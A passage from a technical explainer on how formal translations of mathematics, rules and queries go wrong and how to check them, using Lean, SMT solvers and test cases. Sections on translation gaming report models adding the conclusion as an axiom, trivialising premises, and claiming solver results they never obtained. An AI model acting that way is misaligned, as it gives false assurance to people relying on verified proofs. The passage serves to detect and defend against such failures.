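(=> (and member domestic (> total 100)) (= fee 0))    ; too loose
```

The first version forbids charging non-members, and the third allows the shop to charge members who live abroad. The solver accepts all three.

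A dropped condition can turn a famous conjecture into a false statement. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is about whether certain spaces that resemble a sphere really are spheres. Its Lean version lacked the condition `T2Space`, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally include this condition in the definition of a manifold, so they rarely write it out. Without it, the statement also covered spaces outside that definition and was false. Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of the Lean version, but this has no bearing on the conjecture itself.

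An added hypothesis is harder to notice because it helps the prover. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended hypothesis when the mathematician Boris Alexeev used an AI system, Aristotle, to prove it. The extra hypothesis did no harm because the proof never used it.

It is sometimes unclear whether an added hypothesis is an error. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers use to test provers. From one problem, an equation with three fractions, they removed the hypotheses that the denominators are not zero, because the source text doesn't contain them. But in ordinary mathematics the equation only makes sense if those hypotheses hold, so the original translation was arguably faithful. The hypotheses did make the proof easier, because without them a prover in Lean has to rule out the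 zero cases separately.

A translation can also lose part of the conclusion. Another miniF2F problem is to find the largest value of an expression in three natural numbers that add up to 12. The answer is 112:

```
a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112     -- wrong
IsGreatest S 112                  -- right, with S the set of possible values
```

The first line is too loose because it only sets an upper limit of 112 on the value. A prover could also prove the line with 1,000 in place of 112.

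### The wrong concept from the library

A library definition can have the expected name and still differ from what the source text's author had in mind. One miniF2F problem says that if the cube root of r plus its reciprocal equals 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778:

```
(h : r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3) : r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778                 -- wrong
(hr : 0 ≤ r) (h : r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3) : r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778    -- right
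```

In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's power function uses a more general definition, which gives 1. As a result, some negative numbers satisfy the hypothesis in Lean, although none do in school mathematics, and the conclusion is false for them. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the first version has a counterexample. The second version adds a condition that restores the intended meaning.

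Moalla and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind. Erdős problems 566 and 567 are about ordinary Ramsey numbers, which count the vertices of a graph, but the Lean versions used size Ramsey numbers, which count edges. The Lean versions of three conjectures from a collection called Written on the Wall II also used the wrong graph quantities. One measured the graph instead of its complement, which has edges exactly where the original has none. After the researchers corrected the statements, their system proved two of the three.

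A reader who knows the mathematics but not the library will probably miss such errors, because the names look right.

### Statements with no content

*Formal Conjectures* includes a definition that no polynomial can satisfy. It was supposed to describe polynomials with whole-number coefficients that are all odd:

```
∀ i, Odd (f.coeff i)                     -- wrong
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)       -- right
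```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial therefore has only odd coefficients, so any theorem about all such polynomials is vacuously true. The symptom is a surprisingly short proof, which people may not notice. If the question is whether such a polynomial exists, the answer "no" is just as easy to prove.

Statements with blanks can lose their content in another way. Suppose the task is to find the largest number of certain mathematical objects, called mutually unbiased bases, in six dimensions:

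```
def answer : ℕ := sorry
theorem t : maxBases 6 = answer := sorry
```

A model should replace the first `sorry` with a number, but the statement is too loose to require one. If the model writes `maxBases 6` instead, the theorem becomes `maxBases 6 = maxBases 6`, which Lean accepts at once. Moalla and colleagues replaced that `sorry` with the conjectured answer, 3. They also found that in the Lam–Litt problem, a denominator could be 0 at the starting point. Multiplying both sides of an equation by that denominator left an identity with almost nothing to prove.

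### Joins and filters

A database query often has to combine two tables, and the type of join determines what happens to rows without a match. Take the request "list every student, with exam scores where available":

```
FROM students JOIN exams ON exams.student = students.id          -- wrong
FROM students LEFT JOIN exams ON exams.student = students.id     -- right
```

The first query is too narrow because it leaves out every student who has not taken an exam. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a wrong join of this type between a table of schools and a table of test scores. In another example, the query filtered for schools in the city "Fres", apparently short for Fresno. Such a filter usually matches nothing, and an empty result can look like a genuine answer.

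Ties are another common source of error. Someone who wants to know which customers placed the most orders may get a query that ends in `LIMIT 1`, which returns only one customer even if three tie for first place. The single name looks reasonable, so nothing in the result reveals the mistake. *TAHOE* (2026) has an example of this.

When a query contains two errors, correcting the more obvious one can make the result more believable while leaving it wrong. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), the correct answer was 26 but the query returned 0, which might have made somebody suspicious. Correcting the filters alone would have changed the result to 23, because the query also matched client numbers with account numbers, two columns that have no such link in that database.

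### Assumptions that the source never states

Models also add assumptions of their own. *OptiMind* (2025) examined optimisation models written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and found that it sometimes required whole numbers where the problem allowed fractions:

```
(declare-const litres Int)      ; wrong
(declare-const litres Real)     ; right
```

The first line is too strict, since it rules out buying 2.5 litres. Like the stray limit on chairs, it can exclude the best plan without any sign of this in the answer.

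With contracts, it is harder to decide which assumptions are mistakes. Suppose a clause says that the recipient shall use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement? In logic, this takes an extra premise:

```
∀ u, Uses u → DisclosurePurpose u                  -- the clause
∀ u, DisclosurePurpose u → StatedInAgreement u     -- the extra premise
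∀ u, Uses u → StatedInAgreement u                  -- the conclusion
```

Many readers would assume the second line without noticing. A translation that includes it is stricter than the literal wording but may be what the parties meant.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a hypothesis. They labelled an example "entailment" if the passage cannot be true while the hypothesis is false, "contradiction" if the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" otherwise. When they relabelled 400 examples by these strict rules, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to neutral. They then added variants that supplied a missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples.

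Five models classified the examples in four ways. They answered directly, once with a short prompt and once with a longer, structured one. They also translated each example into logic and worked out the answer from the formulas. Finally, the SMT solver Z3 ran the same formulas.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, structured prompt | Model works from the formulas | Z3 runs the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
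| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%, and with three of the five models the solver scored about the same or lower. Some of these failures were visible. After three rounds of repairs, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations still gave no usable result, compared with none of Claude's.

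For every model, wrong translations that ran without an error led the solver to miss entailments more often than to report false ones. With DeepSeek's translations, the solver missed an entailment in 21.5% of examples and reported a false one in 1.1%. A likely reason is that the translations left out premises, which made them too loose. When the models answered directly with the short prompt, they more often made the opposite error, calling neutral examples entailments, which suggests that they were filling gaps with their own assumptions.

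The models also added premises that were not in the source text. One clause required either party to return all materials on request, but its translation added permissions and an obligation that outlasts the agreement. Prompting the models to write out their assumptions did not reliably produce the right ones.

The high scores in the fourth column are weak evidence that the formulas were good, because the models often reported a result that the solver did not give, even though the prompt told them to run it. Wang and colleagues found that this happened in from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when its invalid translations are excluded.

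The correct labels are also in some doubt. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples, and mostly disagreed about whether an example was neutral or an entailment. According to the conference abstract of *Know Your Limits*, the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between a valid inference and an unjustified assumption. Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement about how much a reader may assume, which people must settle before they can call a translation faithful.

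### How often these errors occur in mathematics

*Formal Conjectures* divides errors into three levels, according to whether the fault lies in the translation, in a source text that leaves something out, or in a source text that is wrong. It reports 291 corrected cases:

| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads an expression differently, for example because of a bracket | 9 | 3% |
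| Translation | Semantic | Numbers or operators behave unexpectedly in Lean | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A quantifier, connective or hypothesis does not match the source | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on something that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as people copied it | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical | The original problem is wrong | 1 | 0.3% |

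About 87% of the errors arose in translation, where the source text was accurate and explicit, so a careful comparison with the source could catch them. For the other 13%, even a word-for-word translation would have been unfaithful. For instance, one of Green's problems is only about sufficiently large N, but the source text omits this condition. The one mathematical error was in Erdős problem 728, where the source text omitted an upper limit, which made the problem trivial.

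The record is a limited guide to what models get wrong. People wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent contributors have used AI tools, and the counts do not separate the two groups. The counts also include only errors that somebody noticed. False statements are probably overrepresented, because failed proofs and successful disproofs draw attention to them.

An audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those in the collection that are not open problems, gives a better idea of the overall rate. It found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven changed the meaning slightly but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The collection requires human review of every contribution, yet at least 14% of the sample was unfaithful, so relying on review alone is risky. The sample included 43 simple test and supporting statements,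 so the rate for research problems may be higher.

In miniF2F, errors that make a statement too loose are far more common than errors that make it unprovable. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. They classed 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, while only 16 were unprovable. This may be partly because people notice when no prover can solve a problem, and other researchers had already repaired five unprovable statements.

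Not all of the 88 simplified statements were wrong. One wrote a logarithm to base 2 as a quotient of two natural logarithms, which means the same thing. The prover Goedel-V2 had solved 31 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in one half of the dataset, but it solved only 19 after the corrections.

### Optimisation models and database queries

Mistakes in optimisation models are split more evenly. *ORSMT* (2026) breaks down 1,905 model-written programs that did not match the mathematics they were supposed to implement:

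| Difference | Programs |
|---|---|
| Allows extra decisions (too loose) | 1,114 |
| Excludes permitted decisions (too tight) | 1,232 |
| Declares variables differently | 922 |
| Ranks decisions differently | 203 |

The categories overlap, and at least 441 programs were both too loose and too tight. Almost two-thirds of all the programs excluded something they should have allowed, and checking the final plan would not reveal that error.

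Constraints cause the most trouble. *ORThought* (2025), a study of logistics problems, found more errors in constraints than in variables or objectives, and wrongly written elements were more common than missing or invented ones. Missing constraints still matter. They made up 37.3% of the errors on one benchmark and 20% on another in *Opt-Verifier* (2026). *OptiMind* lists omitted capacity limits among the recurring mistakes, along with swapped signs for goods entering and leaving a warehouse:

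```
stock_today = stock_before - received + shipped     -- wrong
stock_today = stock_before + received - shipped     -- right
```

The first line allows a warehouse to increase its stock by shipping goods out, and it forbids the ordinary case where a delivery increases the stock.

Few of these errors come from the code. Of the 40 errors that remained in the system described in *SemOPT* (2026), 28 were in the mathematical model, nine in the choice of approach and three in the solver code. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, the only kind that solver error messages help to fix. After *PEARL* (2026) trained a model with solver feedback, code that failed to run accounted for 14.3% of its failures. Most of the rest ran but solved the wrong problem, so training had increased the share of failures that produce no error message.

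Error counts for database queries depend heavily on the database and the model. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) attributes 36.1% of errors on a harder benchmark, BIRD, and 17.7% on an easier one, Spider, to misreading the question or the database. In about 40% of these cases, the query selected or calculated the wrong thing, often by using the wrong numerator or denominator in a ratio. Queries chose the wrong table in 22.4% of these cases on BIRD and 35% on Spider. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o cut this kind of error by 49–80%, depending on the method. Both models are now old, so these percentages are more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating current error rates. In *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a collection of 999 wrong queries, the most frequent errors also involved choosing the wrong columns or tables.

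Letting a model correct its own queries mainly helps with errors that the database reports. In one comparison in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction fixed all but one of the reported errors, excluding timeouts. It did not fix the queries that ran but returned the wrong data.

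## Checks a machine can run without knowing the intended meaning

A program can detect some faults in a translation without any knowledge of the source text. For example, a rule that can never apply is suspicious, whatever its author meant. These checks take little compute, so it makes sense to run them before asking a person to read anything.

| Order | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile the translation | An error message |
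| 2 | List its axioms and placeholders | Anything beyond the standard axioms |
| 3 | Test whether all the premises can hold at once | They contradict each other |
| 4 | Test whether each rule's trigger can occur | A trigger never can |
| 5 | Drop each hypothesis in turn | The conclusion still follows |
| 6 | Try to prove the statement and its negation | Either one is surprisingly easy |

If somebody changes the translation after a failed check, the checks have to start again from the top.

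### Compiling and repairing

A compiler checks that a translation is well formed. It catches missing brackets, mismatched types and library functions that don't exist, such as the `linear f` that Codex generated. But it accepts Xena's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because that version is valid Lean.

Many systems send the error message back to the model and ask for a corrected version. This can change the meaning. Suppose a model translates "members' orders over 100 dollars ship free" but forgets to declare `member`:

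```
(assert (=> (and member (> total 100)) (= fee 0)))     ; error: unknown constant
```

The model can add a line that declares `member`, or it can delete the condition:

```
(assert (=> (> total 100) (= fee 0)))                  ; no error
```

The solver accepts either repair, although the second makes the rule too strict. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a model "could very easily change the semantics" of a translation to make it compile. Comparing the last version with the first is therefore worthwhile, especially to find missing conditions.

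### Axioms and placeholders

In Lean's editor, two blue check marks next to a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, they appear even if the proof relies on an unfinished lemma. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. The list should contain no names other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The name `sorryAx` means that something is unproved. Any other name is an extra assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only if that assumption is sound.

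Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus few-line proof that received the check marks. The proof's axiom list had a fourth entry, from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. A valid proof can use this tactic too, but then the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

Proofs from well-known systems usually pass this check. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs by the provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover and found no `sorry` in any of them. Eleven of Kimina's used `native_decide`, and the rest needed only the standard axioms. But the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs for miniF2F contained the original statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

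The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even when the file doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that needs two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the newer release produces a different proof of a small fact about natural numbers. The extra axiom is `Classical.choice`, so most users can ignore the change, but anyone who promises a particular list should also name the Lean release.

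For rules and logic puzzles, the check is less informative. An SMT file has no separate category for axioms, because every `assert` is one. The command also doesn't list a theorem's own hypotheses. A Lean theorem that assumes `n < 0` for a natural number n can be proved in one line whatever its conclusion, and the axiom list shows no problem.

### Premises that contradict each other

A solver shows that a claim follows from some rules by failing to find a situation in which the rules hold and the claim is false. If the rules contradict each other, they hold in no situation, so the search always fails and every claim follows.

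Take a shop with two rules, "orders over 100 dollars ship free" and "express delivery costs 15 dollars":

```
(declare-const total Real)
(declare-const fee Real)
(declare-const express Bool)
(assert (=> (> total 100) (= fee 0)))
(assert (=> express (= fee 15)))
```

A customer wants express delivery for a 120-dollar order. The table shows what the solver returns as conditions are added to the two rules:

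| Added conditions | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sat` | The rules can hold together |
| total > 100 | `sat` | The first rule can apply |
| express | `sat` | The second rule can apply |
| total = 120, express, fee ≠ 0 | `unsat` | "Delivery is free" follows |
| total = 120, express, fee ≠ 15 | `unsat` | "Delivery costs 15 dollars" follows |
| total = 120, express | `unsat` | No such order can exist |

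The fourth and fifth rows would give the customer two incompatible answers, both supported by solver results. A claim that delivery costs a million dollars would also follow. The last row shows why, and checking this takes only one extra run without the claim.

Checking the rules alone would have missed this conflict, which arises only for large express orders. Repeating the check with the facts of every query is safest. Testing the triggers in pairs can find some conflicts in advance. With 30 rules, this takes 435 runs, which a computer can easily handle, but three rules can conflict even when every pair is compatible.

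Many SMT solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of the given conditions that can't all be true together. If the core leaves out the negated claim, the premises contradict each other. The premises may still be contradictory if the core includes the negated claim, because solvers don't always return the smallest core.

The contradiction may come from the source text. The shop probably meant that *standard* delivery is free above 100 dollars, and a word-for-word translation preserves its mistake. FOLIO, a widely used set of logic problems in English, also contains contradictions. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports contradictory premises in seven of the 203 FOLIO problems it used. In four of them, the premise that James works in the lab is followed by its negation, so models could prove the conclusion both true and false.

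A solver can settle the question for simple arithmetic rules like the shop's, but for more complex ones it may return `unknown`. In Lean, a prover can try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses. If the prover fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory. A concrete example that meets all the hypotheses is better evidence, because it proves they can hold together.

### Triggers that never occur

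A set of rules can be consistent even if one of them can never apply. Suppose the translation of the shop's policy contains the stray line from earlier that limits every total to 50 dollars. The solver returns `sat` for the rules alone, with a 30-dollar order as a witness. But adding the free-delivery rule's condition, `total > 100`, gives `unsat`, so that rule can never apply, and any claim about orders over 100 dollars is vacuously true. This check takes one solver run per rule.

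In temporal logic, the standard example is "every request is eventually answered":

```
always (request → eventually answer)
```

To test a rule that every request must eventually be answered, a program called a model checker looks for a run of the system in which a request is never answered. If the system never receives a request, no such run exists, so the rule holds. Requests may never arrive because the model of the system uses another name for the request signal, or because a user must log in first and the login step can't finish.

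A tool can check that a request is possible by giving the model checker the opposite claim, "no request ever arrives", and confirming that the claim fails. The counterexample is then a run containing a request, which a person can inspect.

yamafaktory's *Formal*, a property checker built on Lean, can run both kinds of test. Its documentation uses the old puzzle of measuring 4 units of water with jugs that hold 3 and 5. The tool checked that neither jug ever overflows, in all 16 states it reached. It also checked that the large jug can hold exactly 4, and returned the six steps that lead there. Without the second check, a model in which nobody could fill a jug would have passed.

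### Hypotheses that make no difference

A hypothesis is unnecessary if the conclusion still follows without it. An unnecessary hypothesis is often harmless, but it can also be a sign that the translation has lost a condition.

The members' rule is again a useful example, with the question of whether a member pays for delivery on a 120-dollar order. The premises are the rule and the two facts that the customer is a member and that the total is 120 dollars. With the faithful translation, removing the membership fact makes the conclusion fail, and the solver returns a counterexample in which a non-member pays 5 dollars. With the translation that lost its `member` condition during repair, the conclusion still follows without that fact. This result points to the missing condition, even though the solver's input didn't specify that membership matters.

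The same idea applies to the rule about requests. If "there is always another answer to come" holds on its own, the part about requests makes no difference. The system might be sending automatic replies whether or not anyone has made a request.

In mathematics, checking which hypotheses a proof uses can show that the result still holds without a hypothesis added by mistake in translation. Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 never used the unintended hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it. If a proof does use a hypothesis that isn't in the source text, somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the translation.

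Contradictory premises make this check unreliable. As long as the contradiction remains, the conclusion still follows when almost any other premise is removed, so it is better to test for contradictions first.

### Statements that are too easy to prove or disprove

It makes sense to try to prove both the translated statement and its negation, since an easy proof can show that the translation is too weak, and a counterexample can show that it is too strong.

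Simple programs can run some of these checks. When the *Formal* tool receives the claim that reversing a list of numbers leaves it unchanged, it tries small lists and returns [0, 1] as a counterexample. For research mathematics, the collection *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on its statements and their negations. People then read any proofs it finds and usually discover a bad translation. Reviewers also run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. A small search takes about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

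A prover can even find faults in the source text. One of the errors caught this way is in Erdős problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs so that connected points have different colours. A draft asked for an enormous graph in which every subgraph of a certain smaller infinite size needs a countably infinite number of colours. The original 1968 paper says "at most" that many, but a 1969 paper omits those two words. Without them, the problem is trivial if one may delete connections when choosing a subgraph, because a subgraph with no connections needs only one colour. AlphaProof found that the problem is also trivial if connections must be kept.

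A short proof of a famous open problem suggests that the formal statement is a mistranslation. Many people have already looked for a proof, so somebody would probably have found a short one, whereas translations commonly overlook the case of zero or include an impossible hypothesis. The proof usually shows where the error is. For instance, if it just sets n to 0, the statement probably needs n > 0.

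This warning has become harder to interpret because AI systems now solve genuine open problems. The collection's frozen test set contained 100 open problems, and 17 have since been reclassified as solved. Thirteen of those have formal proofs, and three turned out to be already settled in the literature. The maintainers inspect the statement by hand whenever an AI system settles an open problem.

The check also misses many errors. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in the collection's audit, although four of them were impossible to prove. Of the three that were weaker than intended, at most two had a trivial shortcut. The search was modest and used a small version of AlphaProof, and the earlier runs may already have removed the easiest cases. Still, a statement that passes a search like this may well be wrong.

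### Fixing the statement before the proof

All these checks test the statement, so they are useful only if it stays the same afterwards. A model that has trouble proving the statement can change it, add a hypothesis or redefine a term. The simplest protection is to put the statement in a separate file, check it, and stop the model from editing that file.

Lean's *Comparator* is a program that then confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file. It needs two files. The trusted one, called the challenge, contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other contains the proposed solution. The program works in four steps:

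1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which keeps any harmful code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem is the same in both, including every definition that the statement depends on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and optionally through a second one.

The comparison has to cover the definitions because the solution could repeat the statement word for word but redefine one of its words. If "prime" were redefined to mean "odd", many theorems about primes would be much easier to prove.

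The manual recommends this procedure for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. If the challenge leaves a blank for an answer, somebody still has to read the answer, because one that only repeats the question, like `maxBases 6`, would pass.

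It helps if the formal statement was written before the proof. The *Formal Conjectures* collection supplied such statements for several results announced in 2026. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and a solution to the Hopf problem, about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also used a statement from the collection, with changes only to notation and other technical details.

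On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, people also review each problem before it enters the benchmark, and the comparator then checks the solutions automatically. A contributor to Lean Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users, recommends challenge files that import nothing outside Mathlib, because they give everyone a clear target.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

The four questions that guided the Riemann hypothesis certification come from Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog. They are meant for any Lean code, and particularly for code that an AI has written:

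| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Someone reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Compile it in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Run the comparator and list the axioms |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Run other kernels on the exported proof |

Even checking that a formal proof compiles can take some effort. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory, according to Xena. He would not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, which it did on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

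The fourth question concerns a rare problem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Running extra kernels is still a sensible precaution, since one command runs all those that come with Lean.

The website Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files against these questions and had the most trouble with the first. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two had stopped compiling under the newest Lean release, and eight theorems used an axiom that the site had said they didn't need. But 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, and the site listed 20 further discrepancies to deal with later. AI agents did the reading, so the count is approximate. The files are also small and import no library, which makes them easier to check than most.

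### Do models bend translations to get a proof?

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could choose a translation that makes the proof easier. Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this, using 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion or its negation. In FOLIO, "uncertain" can also be the right answer.

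In the first part of the experiment, the model wrote everything in one go, under three conditions:

- In the baseline, it could choose its answer freely.
- In the directed condition, the prompt told it which answer to prove, but it could report failure. Each problem ran once for "true" and once for "false".
- The nudged condition added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation may not be sufficient", and the prompt no longer included an example of a model reporting failure.

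In the second part, the model first wrote only the translation, then received it back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. The researchers ran every condition three times and let the models revise their code after compiler errors. They flagged wrong answers, problems where a model proved both "true" and "false", and changes to the fixed translation. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the flagged cases.

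When the models wrote everything in one go, 87–99% of their code compiled, and the researchers found no systematic distortion of the translations. When told to prove a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40–76% of cases instead of forcing a proof. Their proofs led to 124 wrong answers, and the judge model considered the translation faithful in 95 of these. Telling the models which answer to prove may have had some effect, though the numbers are small. The judge found 17 unfaithful translations among the 49 wrong answers with this hint and 12 among the 75 without it.

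Fixing the translation first produced a different picture. GPT-5 added axioms while proving in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers set aside two that involved faulty problems and sorted the remaining 105:

| What the added axiom contained | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't mention | 17 |
| Something with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
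| Something that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to add axioms when it gets stuck. It did so in at least one run on 88 problems. On 73 of those, it also had at least one run without an added axiom, and the runs with one took more attempts on average (2.06 versus 1.31). The set-up may have encouraged this, because the model could not go back and correct a bad translation. An ordinary program could easily detect every addition by comparing the two versions.

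DeepSeek-R1 changed the fixed axioms in only two runs. Its mistakes were in the translation, which had no earlier version to compare against. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city also wins the most at the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The code compiled, the answer was correct, and the judge model missed the error. GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

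Removing premises and testing whether the conclusion still followed would have flagged DeepSeek-R1's translation, because the conclusion followed from one premise alone. Some good translations also have this property, so a person would still have had to read the flagged translation.

The finding that models rarely distort translations in a single pass therefore covers only what the researchers could detect. They looked for errors mainly among the flagged cases, and when they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors the judge had missed. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The result for fixed translations is more useful in practice because locking a translation makes later changes to it visible, although it doesn't make the translation faithful.

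### A consistent statement of the wrong thing

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong version that replaces the equation with a subtraction. Lean rounds the result up to 0 whenever it would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 on. The proof uses no extra axioms, and the comparator and all six kernel checks accepted it. Trying the number 20 exposes the error, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

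A suspiciously short proof can reveal a wrong translation, but many wrong translations don't have one. All of DeepSeek's proofs had passed the axiom check, yet when Yang and colleagues used a text-similarity model to compare DeepSeek's miniF2F test statements with their source texts, it flagged 15.2% as mismatched. Similarity is a crude measure, but the figure is close to the rate experts had found by hand.

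The earlier slip of writing "at least 100 dollars" for "over 100 dollars" passes all these checks. The mistranslated rule compiles, contradicts nothing and applies to many orders. The answer for a 120-dollar order depends on the total, as it should, and no prover can show that the rule is trivial or impossible, because it is a sensible rule for a shop. It differs from the real rule only for an order of exactly 100 dollars, so somebody has to know what the shop charges for that order to notice the error.

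## Testing a translation on cases whose answer is known

Anyone who knows the rule can test a translation without reading its formulas, the way programmers test a program. They pick a case, write down the right result in advance, and compare it with the translation's result. For example, the shop's manager knows what delivery should cost on an order of exactly 100 dollars and can check whether the translation gives the same amount.

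### Testing the shipping rule

For a rule, a test is a situation together with a verdict, allowed or forbidden. To test whether the shop may charge 5 dollars on a 100-dollar order, the tester adds two facts to the translated rule:

```
(assert (= total 100))
(assert (= fee 5))
(check-sat)            ; right result: sat
```

Here `sat` means allowed and `unsat` means forbidden. For orders up to 100 dollars, the website's rule allows both a charge and free delivery. The table shows five tests of one faithful and six wrong translations, with wrong results in bold:

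| Translation | 99, fee 5 | 99, fee 0 | 100, fee 5 | 101, fee 5 | 101, fee 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 ships free (faithful) | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Only orders over 100 ship free, and all of them do | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| At least 100 ships free | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** | forbidden | allowed |
| Over 1,000 ships free | allowed | allowed | allowed | **allowed** | allowed |
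| The two halves swapped | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed | **allowed** | allowed |
| A stray limit of 50 on every total | **forbidden** | **forbidden** | **forbidden** | forbidden | **forbidden** |
| 101 or more ships free | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

Each amount exposes a mistake that the other two don't. The 100-dollar order exposes "at least 100", which passed every check that a machine could run without being given the rule. Some tests should expect `sat` because the stray limit forbids every order in the table, so it passes the one test that expects `unsat` and fails the others.

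The last translation passes all five tests, although it lets the shop charge for delivery on an order of 100.50 dollars. An order of 100.01 dollars is a better test than one of 101 because it is the smallest amount over 100.

### Choosing the cases

A reasonable set of test cases contains a few ordinary cases, the values on each side of every boundary, and some cases that the translation must reject. It should also include cases where two plausible readings give different results. Suppose a customer has a 110-dollar basket and a 15-dollar discount code. Delivery is free if the shop uses the total before the discount, but the shop may charge for it if it uses the total after. The translation has only one total, so the tester has to decide which one it represents before entering this case.

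Test cases with known answers can be very small. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), the task is to find the shared elements of two lists. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the answer is [2, 3] on any reading. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the answer is [2] if repeats don't count and [2, 2] if they do.

However, small cases can fail to reveal a mistaken upper limit. The workshop's stray limit of 8 chairs makes no difference in a test with only 12 hours of work. A better test changes what tables or chairs earn so that the best plan is obvious. If tables earn nothing, the workshop should spend all 60 hours on 20 chairs. If chairs earn nothing, the best plan has five tables, because each table still needs two chairs and the set takes 12 hours.

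| Change | Right result | With the stray limit c ≤ 8 | With the reversed rule 2c ≥ t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables earn nothing | 400 dollars | 160 | 400 |
| Chairs earn nothing | 250 dollars | 200 | 400 |

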